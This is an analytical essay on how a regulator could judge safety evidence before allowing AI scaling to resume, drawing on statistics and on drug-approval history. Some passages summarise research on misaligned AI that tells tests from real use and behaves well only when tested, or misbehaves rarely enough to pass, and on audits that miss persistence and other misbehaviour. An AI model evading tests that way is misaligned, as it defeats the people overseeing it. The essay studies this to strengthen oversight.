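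Developers may also be able to choose how large a study to run. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves that a company whose drug is worse than the existing treatment does best with the smallest trial the regulator allows, because a small trial costs less and its result depends more on luck. A judge would therefore have to set a minimum study size as well as the pass mark, and calculate the limit from the cost of the cheapest permitted study.

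### Trying again

So far the developer has had only one attempt. If a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing each time, ten independent attempts give it a 40% chance of passing at least once. With 27 attempts, as many as Meta had on Chatbot Arena, the chance would be 75%.

Repeated attempts also make a pass much weaker evidence. Suppose one method in ten works, and the test passes a working method 80% of the time and a worthless one 5% of the time. If developers test 1,000 methods once each, 80 of the 100 working methods pass, along with 45 of the 900 worthless ones, so a method that passes has a 64% chance of working. If developers instead test each method up to ten times and report any pass, nearly all the working methods pass, but so do about 361 of the worthless ones. The chance that a passing method works falls to about 22%, and a judge who saw only the successful attempts would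 still believe it was 64%.

Retrying does not always defeat deterrence. Tetenov points out that if one attempt loses money on average, ten attempts at full price do too. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach a similar conclusion about studies that test several hypotheses at once. In their model, a regulator should correct for the number of hypotheses to the extent that research costs don't rise with that number. If costs rise in proportion, no correction is necessary.

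AI developers are probably closer to the case where costs are fixed, because building a good test takes a lot of work but running it again on a slightly retrained model costs little. If $100 million paid for ten tries with a false-pass rate of 0.5% each, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 4.9%, and the expected prize would be $978 million. To bring the overall chance back to 0.5%, the judge would have to know how many tries there were and cut the rate for each to about 0.05%.

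### Stopping while the results look good

A developer can gain a similar advantage within a single study by checking the results as they come in and stopping as soon as they look good enough. Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated in 1969 that if a test is designed to have a 5% false-pass rate, five evenly spaced checks raise that rate to 14% and ten raise it to 19%. If the developer can keep checking forever, a false pass eventually becomes certain. The developer can do all this without fabricating or hiding any results.

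In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) worked out which arrangements still deter worthless products when the developer can stop testing at any time. Their solution is a running score that rises and falls like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the method works. Suppose a model trained with a worthless method behaves well in 50% of test scenarios, and one trained with a working method behaves well in 80%. Each good result then multiplies the score by 1.6 (80% divided by 50%), and each bad result multiplies it by 0.4 (20% divided by 50%).

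For a worthless method these changes balance out on average, so the developer cannot raise the expected score above 1 by choosing when to stop. The chance of the score ever reaching 200 is therefore at most one in 200, so a pass mark of 200 keeps the false-pass rate to at most 0.5%, however often the developer looks at the results. Twelve good results in a row would be enough to pass, but a working method would typically need around 30 scenarios.

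This approach can also cover a restart in stages, with the developer getting a reward each time the score reaches a new level. To deter worthless methods, the judge divides each reward by the score that triggers it and keeps the total at or below the cost of the study. With a $100 million study, the judge could allow a limited restart worth $5 billion at a score of 100, which uses up $50 million of that limit, and a further step worth $10 billion at a score of 200, which uses up the rest. This seems the most useful idea in this literature for a gradual restart like Plan A's. But the judge needs to know how often a worthless method would behave well, and nobody knows that for alignment.

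### Persuading a judge with honest research

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) treats research as a form of persuasion. In its model, a company pays for research and publishes all the results, and a judge decides whether to approve the product. The company wants approval whether or not the product works. If the judge cannot ask for more research, the company applies as soon as the evidence is just good enough for the judge to approve, and gives up if the results become too discouraging.

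For example, suppose that 30 methods out of 100 work, and that the judge breaks even by approving a method with a 75% chance of working. If research costs almost nothing, companies can study each method until the judge's confidence either reaches 75% or falls to practically zero. All 30 working methods reach 75%, but so do ten worthless ones. The judge approves all 40, and 75% of them work, as expected. Because 75% is the break-even point, the judge gains no more on average than by refusing everything. If the companies had kept studying each method until it was clear whether it worked, the judge would have approved only the 30 that did.

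A judge does better by committing to a standard before the research starts. If research is free and delay does no harm, the judge can insist on full information and avoid both kinds of error. When research is expensive, a very high standard makes companies abandon good products too early. Henry and Ottaviani find that a judge who can commit should then choose a more lenient standard than one who keeps asking for further evidence. If research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society may do better by letting the company decide when to stop and apply.

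It is not obvious which case fits a halt in AI scaling. Safety tests are cheap compared with what a developer gains by passing them, which favours a demanding standard set in advance. But delay is very expensive for developers, and Henry and Ottaviani count the company's profits as part of society's gain. Someone who mainly wanted to prevent a catastrophe would give those profits much less weight.

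### When chosen results help the judge

A company might also run a test many times and report only the best results. This can leave the judge better informed than the same number of results picked at random would. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, prove that whether it does depends on the distribution of the errors.

Suppose a company tests one method ten times and reports the highest score. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score is too high by 1.54 on average. A judge who knows that there were ten tests can subtract 1.54. The remaining error has a standard deviation of only about 0.59, because the best of ten varies less than a single result does. The best score is therefore more informative than one picked at random, though less informative than all ten together. With exponential errors, where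 large values are more common, the best of ten varies more than a single result, and Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection always harms the judge.

Selection can even help a judge who does not suspect it, if they start out strongly inclined to refuse, because they then turn down fewer good products. But uncertainty about the number of tests tends to make the judge's decisions worse. A judge would often face this uncertainty with AI developers, who can run thousands of tests internally without telling anyone. The judge would not know the distribution of the errors either.

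### Where the models fail for AI

In a well-run drug trial, researchers assign patients to the drug or the placebo at random, so a regulator can calculate the false-pass rate, which is the chance that a useless drug will appear to work. An alignment test has no equivalent of random assignment. Researchers could estimate its false-pass rate by trying it on methods they already knew to be unsafe. Even if none passed, they would need to try about 600 to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.5%, and about 60,000 to be as confident that it was below one in 20,000. They would also have to assume that future methods would fail in similar ways.

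Developers currently measure how often a model behaves badly in constructed scenarios, which is useful to know but is not the chance that an unsafe model would pass. In the audits that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, an automated auditor puts each model through 16 such scenarios, 20 times each, and another AI model grades whether the audited model tried to weaken human control over it. The testers drop runs in which the grader thinks the model recognised the test. The chance that an unsafe model would pass may also change as models get larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a toy model in which audits add the failures they find to those already known. In that toy model, if the audits miss more failures as systems get larger, measured alignment can stay flat while true alignment falls towards zero.

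The arithmetic of repeated attempts assumes that they are independent, which is also doubtful. The 0.0625% in the FDA table comes from multiplying a 2.5% false-pass rate by itself. If both trials had the same flaw, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%, and at that rate a placebo with a $10 billion market would earn $200 million on average instead of losing $44 million. Alignment tests can easily share flaws because they are all run on the same model. In the Beam audits, every case of unauthorized persistence, one kind of misbehaviour, came from a single scenario, so the 320 runs may provide much less information than 320 independent runs would.

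The 40% figure for ten tries can also be too high if the attempts share a flaw, because the same flaw would make the method fail each time. But developers learn from each failure and adjust the method, so later attempts may have better odds than the first.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, show that the value of a clean test record can depend heavily on whether a system's misbehaviour is independent of the testing. They imagine an AI system that is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned system misbehaves in 1% of tasks at random, then after 1,000 clean tests the odds that the system is misaligned are below one in 20,000. But if a misaligned system can tell tests from real use, it can behave well in every test, and the odds remain even. A third kind of misaligned system plans ahead but cannot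 tell the two apart. Its best strategy is to misbehave about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and then causing about ten failures in 10,000 real uses. Making tests more realistic may therefore help more than running more of them.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply the deterrence condition to AI and find that a company can pass a checklist by mixing models that each fail it. They assume that the regulator can see only how a service behaves. Suppose a service must average at least 70 for honesty and at least 70 for resisting misuse. One model scores 95 and 50, and another scores 50 and 95, so both fail. A company could pass by sending each request to one of the two at random, which would average 72.5 on both measures. A regulator who tightened the rule to exclude every such mixture would also exclude some services that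 met the original requirement. This weakens the case for relying on several varied tests, though an inspector with access to the company's systems could catch the mixing.

The deterrence condition depends only on the developer's own costs and gains, and leaves out the harm a false pass does to everyone else. Hossain and colleagues think an ineffective drug would rarely earn blockbuster revenue, because the market and monitoring after approval would generally expose it. But developers might not be able to undo a restart of AI scaling. Henry and Ottaviani do treat approval as irreversible, but in their model a bad approval causes a fixed loss, which enough good approvals can outweigh.

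Suppose instead that a false pass would do 100 times as much harm as a correct pass would do good. If one method in ten worked and the test passed 80% of those, the false-pass rate would have to be below about 0.09% for approval to be worth the risk. That is more than five times stricter than the 0.5% needed for deterrence. If the harm were 10,000 times as great as the good, the limit would be about one in 112,000, and researchers would need about 340,000 methods known to be unsafe to check that the test met it.

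## What happened when drug regulators accepted early signs of benefit?

Drug regulators have relied on proxies for decades, and researchers have since been able to check how often those proxies correctly predicted benefit to patients. To get ordinary approval in the United States, a company must normally show the FDA that its drug helps patients live longer, feel better or function better. Trials that measure this can take years. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement used in place of the outcome patients care about. In cancer trials it is often tumour size, and in early HIV trials it was often a count of the immune cells that the virus destroys.

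In 1992, in response to the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval, a faster route that lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease once trials show an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. If they do, the FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one. If they don't, or if the company delays the trial unreasonably, the FDA can ask the company to withdraw the drug, and can start proceedings to remove it if the company refuses. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022) counts 278 accelerated approvals over those 29 years. A government would be taking a similar approach if it let AI companies resume scaling on early evidence and planned to check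 the rest later.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint came before accelerated approval existed. Survivors of a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers, which are a risk factor for sudden death. Two drugs that suppress these beats well, flecainide and encainide, reached the American market in 1986 and 1987. The FDA had approved them for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for milder ones that caused symptoms. But Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes a large marketing campaign that played down their risks, and doctors who commonly used them to suppress benign extra beats. The manufacturers estimated that by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

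Nobody had yet tested whether suppressing the beats saved lives. In June 1987, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US government's heart institute, began enrolling heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild or no symptoms. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs (the third was moricizine) to see whether any of them suppressed the beats. A drug did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these patients, for whom a drug had already met the proxy, entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to receive the drug or a placebo.

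According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. There were 33 deaths and cardiac arrests caused by irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, among patients on the drugs and nine among those on placebo. The trial's safety board had not expected this, and the investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. They continued testing moricizine but stopped that early too, in August 1991, because of excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

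This was a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. The beats did correlate with risk, but suppressing them evidently did not fix whatever was endangering these patients. The drugs also did harm of their own, by a mechanism the investigators could not identify.

Drug companies had helped to choose the proxy. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) relays the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of a conference that the FDA and the companies organised together. The experts there had to decide whether trials should count deaths or could count extra heartbeats instead. The cardiologist who led the panel had company support, and most speakers favoured counting extra heartbeats, which was cheaper. Critics asked several times for a proper discussion of this measure but did not get one. The FDA accepted it, although several of its staff acknowledged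 that suppressing extra heartbeats did not guarantee that a drug worked. Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument that Holman's account is correct. If it is, the companies gained a large advantage before any trial began by helping to decide what the trials would measure.

The number of people the drugs killed is easy to overstate. The writer Thomas Moore alleged in *Deadly Medicine* that the death toll was comparable to that of a war. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration approval of flecainide and encainide* (1997) compared national death rates from coronary disease with sales of the drugs, and found that the rates fell steadily from 1982 to 1991, with no rise when sales peaked. An excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have been visible. However, total sales of the broader class of drugs did not grow when the new ones were introduced, so doctors may mostly have switched patients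 from older drugs. If the older drugs were also dangerous, the harm would not have shown up in the comparison.

Doctors can also apply a good trial's result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they extended CAST's result, without direct evidence, to many heart patients unlike those in the trial.

### How often do the early signs hold up?

*Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined approvals from 2013 to 2023, using FDA data, trial records, journal articles and company press releases. It counted each approved use separately, since one drug may treat several cancers, and found 129 uses of 59 drugs. The FDA had approved 46 of these uses by 2017, which gave the companies more than five years to finish their confirmatory trials. Twenty of the 46 (43%) turned out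 to help patients live longer or better, 19 did not, and seven had no results yet.

The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to ordinary approval, so it converted at least nine without evidence that patients lived longer or better. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), an article by the American Association for Cancer Research, reports that 40% of the 48 conversions in the whole group rested on evidence that patients lived longer. Another 44% rested on progression-free survival (the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies), which is also a surrogate. The FDA converted one approval even though the confirmatory trial had failed.

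The evidence used to convert accelerated approvals into regular ones also seems to have become more like the evidence used to grant them. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that none of the 28 conversions up to 2020 relied on response rates (the share of patients whose tumours shrank), but seven of the 19 from 2021 to 2023 did. Confirming one surrogate with another gives the regulator much less information than measuring survival would, though slower tumour growth may well be worth something to a patient. Cliff also points out that the FDA loses much of its leverage when it converts an approval, because it then becomes harder to get further trials finished on time or to withdraw the drug.

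Newer counts covering a longer period are similar. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* reports that the FDA gave accelerated approval to 167 uses of cancer drugs between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them (61%) to full approval, companies had withdrawn 31 (19%), and 34 were still pending. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examines 102 conversions from the same three decades. Only 34 of the confirmatory trials showed a significant effect on survival, though some of the other drugs may have helped in other ways. Of the 35 trials that reported on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement.

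The drugs that extended survival took a median of about two years to move from accelerated to ordinary approval, and the others took nearly four. Repeated delays in a confirmatory result are therefore a mild warning about the drug. A judge might reasonably treat a delayed safety study from an AI developer the same way, although good studies can also be slow.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, got cancer drugs early through accelerated approvals granted from 2012 to 2020. About 45% of these patients received a drug that extends survival for its approved use, and 17% received one for a use that companies later withdrew. Early access added about 76,000 years of life in total and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000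 for each year gained. Most of the approvals did not extend anyone's life, and three, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain.

### Aducanumab

The FDA turned to a proxy when it approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, after better evidence had disappointed. Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,650 patients each. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* reports that patients with early disease received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks, while doctors tracked their decline on a standard dementia scale. Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019 after a planned interim analysis of the combined data indicated that they were unlikely to succeed.

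Biogen then added three more months of data, looked at the trials separately, and reversed its verdict in October 2019. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined more slowly than those on placebo. In ENGAGE, as *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* points out, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo, and the low dose showed no benefit in either trial. Relying on the better of two trials amounts to requiring success in only one, the loosest of the rules that Bates and colleagues compared.

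In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers to review the evidence. Ten of the 11 members voted against the drug and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*. The FDA did not ask them whether a reduction in amyloid could serve as a surrogate endpoint. Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022) reports that congressional investigators later found the agency had considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months before abruptly switching to the accelerated route. AJMC (2025) quotes the US health department's inspector general, who similarly describes the FDA turning to a surrogate when it seemed that the drug could not win ordinary approval by showing a benefit to patients.

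The FDA granted accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on June 7, 2021, because it reduced amyloid plaque. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* notes that the agency gave Biogen nine years to complete a confirmatory trial. Three of the agency's advisers resigned. Biogen had estimated that sales could peak at $18 billion a year, according to Medical Xpress (2022), and initially charged $56,000 per patient per year.

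European and Japanese regulators declined to approve aducanumab in December 2021. In April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in randomised trials, which removed most of the American market. *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* records that Biogen gave up on the drug in January 2024, citing other priorities and denying any concern about safety or effectiveness. The confirmatory trial had not produced results by then, so the promised check never took place. Medicare's refusal to pay outside trials probably did more to end the drug than the FDA, which did not force it off the market.

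The inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about only three, including this one. Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* names the other two as Exondys, for muscular dystrophy, and Makena, for preventing premature birth. The FDA approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers.

### Deadlines and user fees

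Regulators also face pressure to decide quickly. Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and patients and companies complained that it was too slow. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies would pay fees to fund more FDA staff and the agency would aim to review 90% of applications within a set period. The period was 12 months for standard drugs, later cut to ten, and six months for urgently needed ones. If the FDA missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

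*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied how the deadlines changed the FDA's decisions, using 1,034 drugs it had approved since 1950. After the law passed, approvals peaked just before the deadline, which they had not done before. Under the six-month limit, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold.

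They then compared what happened to 337 drugs after approval. For drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of later getting a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 3.27 times those for other drugs. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but that figure is very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn. The published standard error gives a plausible range of about 1.5 to 32, so the evidence that the odds were higher is much stronger than the evidence for how much higher.

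The deadline might not be to blame if difficult drugs take longer to review. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing drugs with similar characteristics. They still found more safety problems near the deadline, but they accept that an observational study cannot rule out other explanations. They suspect that reviewers run short of time for the last steps, such as writing the safety label and consulting outside experts. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee.

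The effect of the fees themselves is harder to determine, because they arrived in the same law as the deadlines and this study can't separate the two. The extra staff presumably improved some reviews. The FDA could also meet its target by refusing a drug on time, so the fees rewarded speed and did not directly reward approval. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone notices a missed deadline at once, whereas the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. Decisions are also hurried for reasons other than fees. The Cato Institute describes research on approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, which found that 18.64% came in December, more than double the average for any other month. Drugs approved just before informal deadlines such as the end of the year also had more adverse effects.

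This matters for how a government writes the timetable for restarting AI scaling. A review deadline limits how long reviewers may take, which pushes them to decide before they are ready. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a minimum, so it would create less of this pressure, unless everyone came to treat its last day as the date permission was due.

### The 2022 reform and the case for the defence

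In December 2022, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before accelerated approval. Companies must also report on their progress about every six months. The FDA had said in 2014 guidance that it expected the trial to be running, or at least its plan to be final, by the time of approval, so the law mostly let the agency require what it already expected. HealthDay (2024) reports that the changes also let the FDA withdraw approvals more quickly. A company has much less reason to hurry a trial once its drug is on sale, and patients may not want to risk a placebo when they can get the drug from their doctor. Starting the trial before approval reduces both problems. But the law does not guarantee that the trial will measure survival or quality of life, and Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that this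 is at least as big a weakness as delayed trials.

The best defence of accelerated approval is its original purpose, which was to get HIV drugs to patients sooner. Beakes-Read and colleagues report that 65% of the 52 accelerated approvals in the first decade were for infectious diseases. The FDA eventually converted 44 of the 52 to full approval, after a median of 3.9 years. If it had waited for the final evidence, patients would presumably have got many of these drugs several years later, and in the early 1990s many people with AIDS would have died before then. The time saved may be somewhat shorter than this suggests, since companies might have finished their trials faster if they could not sell the drug until then.

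Beakes-Read and colleagues all worked for Amgen, a drug company, and present the pathway favorably. They write that the FDA confirms a benefit in the "vast majority" of cases. By the end of 2021, the FDA had converted 139 approvals and 32 had ended in withdrawal, so 81% of the decided cases were conversions. But this counts every conversion as a proven benefit, which is doubtful given Liu and colleagues' results for cancer drugs. The median time to withdrawal is 3.5 years for drugs approved since 2012, compared with about ten years for earlier ones. Part of this difference exists because the slowest withdrawals of recent drugs have not happened yet.

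Still, regulators in Europe and Japan rejected aducanumab, and nearly a quarter of the cancer uses that have had a final decision ended in withdrawal. Even people who campaigned for faster approval disagree about it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS advocate who came to regret it, saying "We have arrived in hell", because it had put toxic drugs on sale without rigorous evidence that they worked.

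### How far the comparison goes

Research milestones for AI resemble surrogate endpoints. Both involve a proxy that people can measure now, a company that loses money until it gets permission, and an official whom others will blame for any delay. The trouble in CAST and the aducanumab case came from decisions about which measurement to accept, which analysis to believe and how much evidence to leave for later, and it didn't depend on anyone faking a trial. Companies waiting to resume scaling would have the same opportunities to influence those decisions, and probably more, since medical researchers at least agree that death is the outcome to avoid and know how to count deaths.

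The main difference between drug approval and AI scaling is how errors are discovered. CAST exposed a deadly mistake with 1,455 people because each was a separate case and half had taken a placebo. A decision to resume scaling has no placebo group, and thousands of runs of one model are not separate cases. A confirmatory trial would also be an odd requirement, because developers would have to train the more powerful model to learn how it behaves. Even if they scaled in small steps, they would be experimenting with the kind of model they were worried about.

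A regulator can also take a drug off the market. This may take years, and people may die in the meantime, but the harm largely stops when patients stop taking the drug. A developer can shut down a model but can't retrieve a stolen copy, and a government would find it hard to make rivals forget a training method they had learned after the restart. AI might also have no equivalent of Medicare. An insurer has its own reasons to refuse an expensive drug that may not work, whereas customers would probably be glad to pay for a more capable AI model, whether or not the safety milestone behind it was sound.

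Another difference is that accelerated approval can tolerate many failures, because a few drugs help enormously and a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it. A 43% success rate may be acceptable for cancer drugs, but it would be terrible for decisions to resume scaling, where one false pass could do more harm than many correct ones do good.

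## Can funders tilt the evidence without anyone falsifying a result?

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to judge the heart drugs that CAST later found to be deadly. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, while Morganroth and Winkle counted extra heartbeats, which was quicker and made the drugs look better. Drug companies funded the studies that counted extra heartbeats.

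Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that this was enough to mislead the whole field without corrupting anyone. Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after working with the companies. But researchers with company money published a lot, wrote textbooks, organised conferences and advised the FDA. Before long, researchers without company money were counting heartbeats too. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled their contracts with him.

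Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. It requires researchers who use different methods, a system that rewards the productive ones, and a company that can choose whom to pay. Alignment research seems to meet all three conditions.

### Funding the teams that report a pass

Suppose 200 teams each test an unsafe AI model. Half use a lenient test that passes an unsafe model 30% of the time, and half use a strict test that passes one 5% of the time. The lenient teams report 30 passes and the strict teams five, so the overall false-pass rate is 17.5%. A company then renews only the grants of the 35 teams that reported a pass. Thirty of those teams, or 86%, use the lenient test. When the 35 teams test the next batch of unsafe models, their false-pass rate is about 26%. After another round of selection, 97% of the funded teams use the lenient test and the rate is about 29%.

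The company can tilt the evidence just by preferring favorable results. It doesn't need to know which test is lenient, and no team has to change its method or hide a result.

The tilt is smaller if many of the models are safe. If half the models were safe and both tests passed 90% of the safe ones, only 56% of the teams reporting a pass would use the lenient test, and the false-pass rate would rise to about 19%. So a judge most needs a good test when most safety methods don't work, which is also when this kind of funding does the most damage.

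Holman and Bruner simulated the process with 20 researchers choosing between two treatments. The better one succeeds 50% of the time and the company's drug 45%. Each researcher keeps testing whichever treatment they currently believe is better, shares the results, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. But they measure success in slightly different ways, so the drug looks better under some methods than others. The company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method raises the drug's apparent success rate by more than three percentage points. Occasionally a newcomer replaces a researcher and learns the methods of one of the others, most likely a productive one.

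The researchers settled on the better treatment less often as the company spent more. When they all measured success the same way, the company had nobody to select, so its money did no harm. Disagreement about methods caused some errors even without company money.

Holman and Bruner then added an independent public funder. When this funder supported the most productive researchers, the bias got worse, because the company had already made its favourites productive. The community did better when the public funder ignored company-funded work in judging applicants. In the example of the 200 teams, if company grants let the 35 favoured teams run three studies each while the others ran one, a public funder looking for a strong record would probably choose the same 35.

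The simulated researchers never argue about one another's methods, which real scientists do all the time. This probably makes the model too pessimistic. Still, the cardiologists regularly held conferences with dissenters present and didn't change their minds until CAST.

### Choosing which results to show

A company can also leave the research alone and choose which results to publicise. In December 1953, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to respond to the evidence that smoking causes cancer with their own science. The next year, their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised studies that suited the industry.

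*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) distinguishes two parts of this strategy, both of which can work without any false results. In selective sharing, a company publicises independent studies that happen to favour it. In biased production, it runs its own studies and publishes only the favourable ones.

In Weatherall and colleagues' model, scientists compare an established option that works 50% of the time with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55%. Policymakers hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every genuine result that favours the worse option. Under many of the conditions the researchers tried, the scientists became almost certain that the new option was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that it was worse.

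Funders can tilt the evidence by paying for many small studies and selecting the results that suit them. If an established treatment works half the time and a better one works 55% of the time, the better one has about a 26% chance of succeeding in fewer than half the patients in a study of ten, and so looking worse. In a study of 1,000 patients, the chance is below 0.1%. A propagandist with enough money for 1,000 patients would therefore be very unlikely to get a misleading result from one large study, but could expect about 26 from 100 small ones. On average, those 26 would show the better treatment working about 35% of the time. AI developers, whose tests are cheap, would have plenty of misleading results to choose from.

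Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists. But when they listened to a fixed number, they often did worse as the field grew, because the extra studies gave the propagandist more stray results to pass on. Sharing other people's work can also be more effective than producing biased studies, because it costs less and the researchers have no tie to the company. The tobacco committee even supported a researcher whose sound work linked asbestos to lung cancer, because it drew attention to a cause other than smoking. An AI company could similarly fund excellent research on how people misuse models and leave others to study whether models deceive their users.

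The comparison with tobacco is imperfect because a company that wants to resume scaling has to convince a judge that a safety method works, and the judge may well start out sceptical. The tobacco companies only needed to sustain doubt, and the policymakers in the model initially lean towards the propagandist's side. Tobacco's strategy would be more useful to a company trying to prevent a halt. The policymakers in the model also take each result at face value, whereas a judge who knew that a company had chosen the results could discount them.

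Trying to be fair can make it harder for a judge to reach the truth. In another version of the model, a journalist reports one result from each side in every round. Policymakers still move towards the truth, but much more slowly than if they saw every result, because the weaker side gets as much coverage as the stronger one. A hearing on a research milestone that invited one optimist and one pessimist could have the same effect.

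### How large is the tilt in medicine?

Medical researchers have often measured how company funding affects study findings. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers on the subject in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Studies with company sponsorship were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the company's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies favoured a product, the first ratio would mean that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence moderate for results and low for conclusions. They had only four papers comparing findings about harms, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference. This gap matters for AI because a safety milestone is closer to a finding about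 harm than to one about benefit.

The sponsored studies were no worse on most standard checks of quality, and they were better at blinding, which keeps people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment. Someone who judged the studies one at a time would therefore probably miss the bias. It was easier to see in the researchers' conclusions, which matched the results less often in sponsored studies.

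Researchers can measure selective publication more directly when a regulator holds a complete record. Drug companies have to give the FDA the results of every trial they run to get a drug approved, including trials that are never published. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what appeared in journals.

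| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, but according to the FDA's files only 51% were. The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. Turner's group could not tell how much of this came from companies and authors holding back papers and how much from journals rejecting them. Publishing a negative trial didn't always make the result clear either. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* followed 105 antidepressant trials, including these 74. Of the 15 that journals published as negative, five had a summary suggesting that the drug worked.

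The bias has since shrunk. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update, examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Companies had openly reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect had fallen by about half. In between, leading journals had begun to require researchers to register trials in advance, and Congress had required registration and reporting by law for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part, though lawsuits and bad publicity may also have helped. The government has been slow to enforce the law and left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

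Comparisons of sponsored and independent studies can mislead because companies may sponsor better drugs. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with only company funding, against 80% of those with mixed funding, but the two groups tested different drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by looking at psychiatric trials that compared the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that only Effexor's maker funded, but in one of the three with other funding. Overall, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

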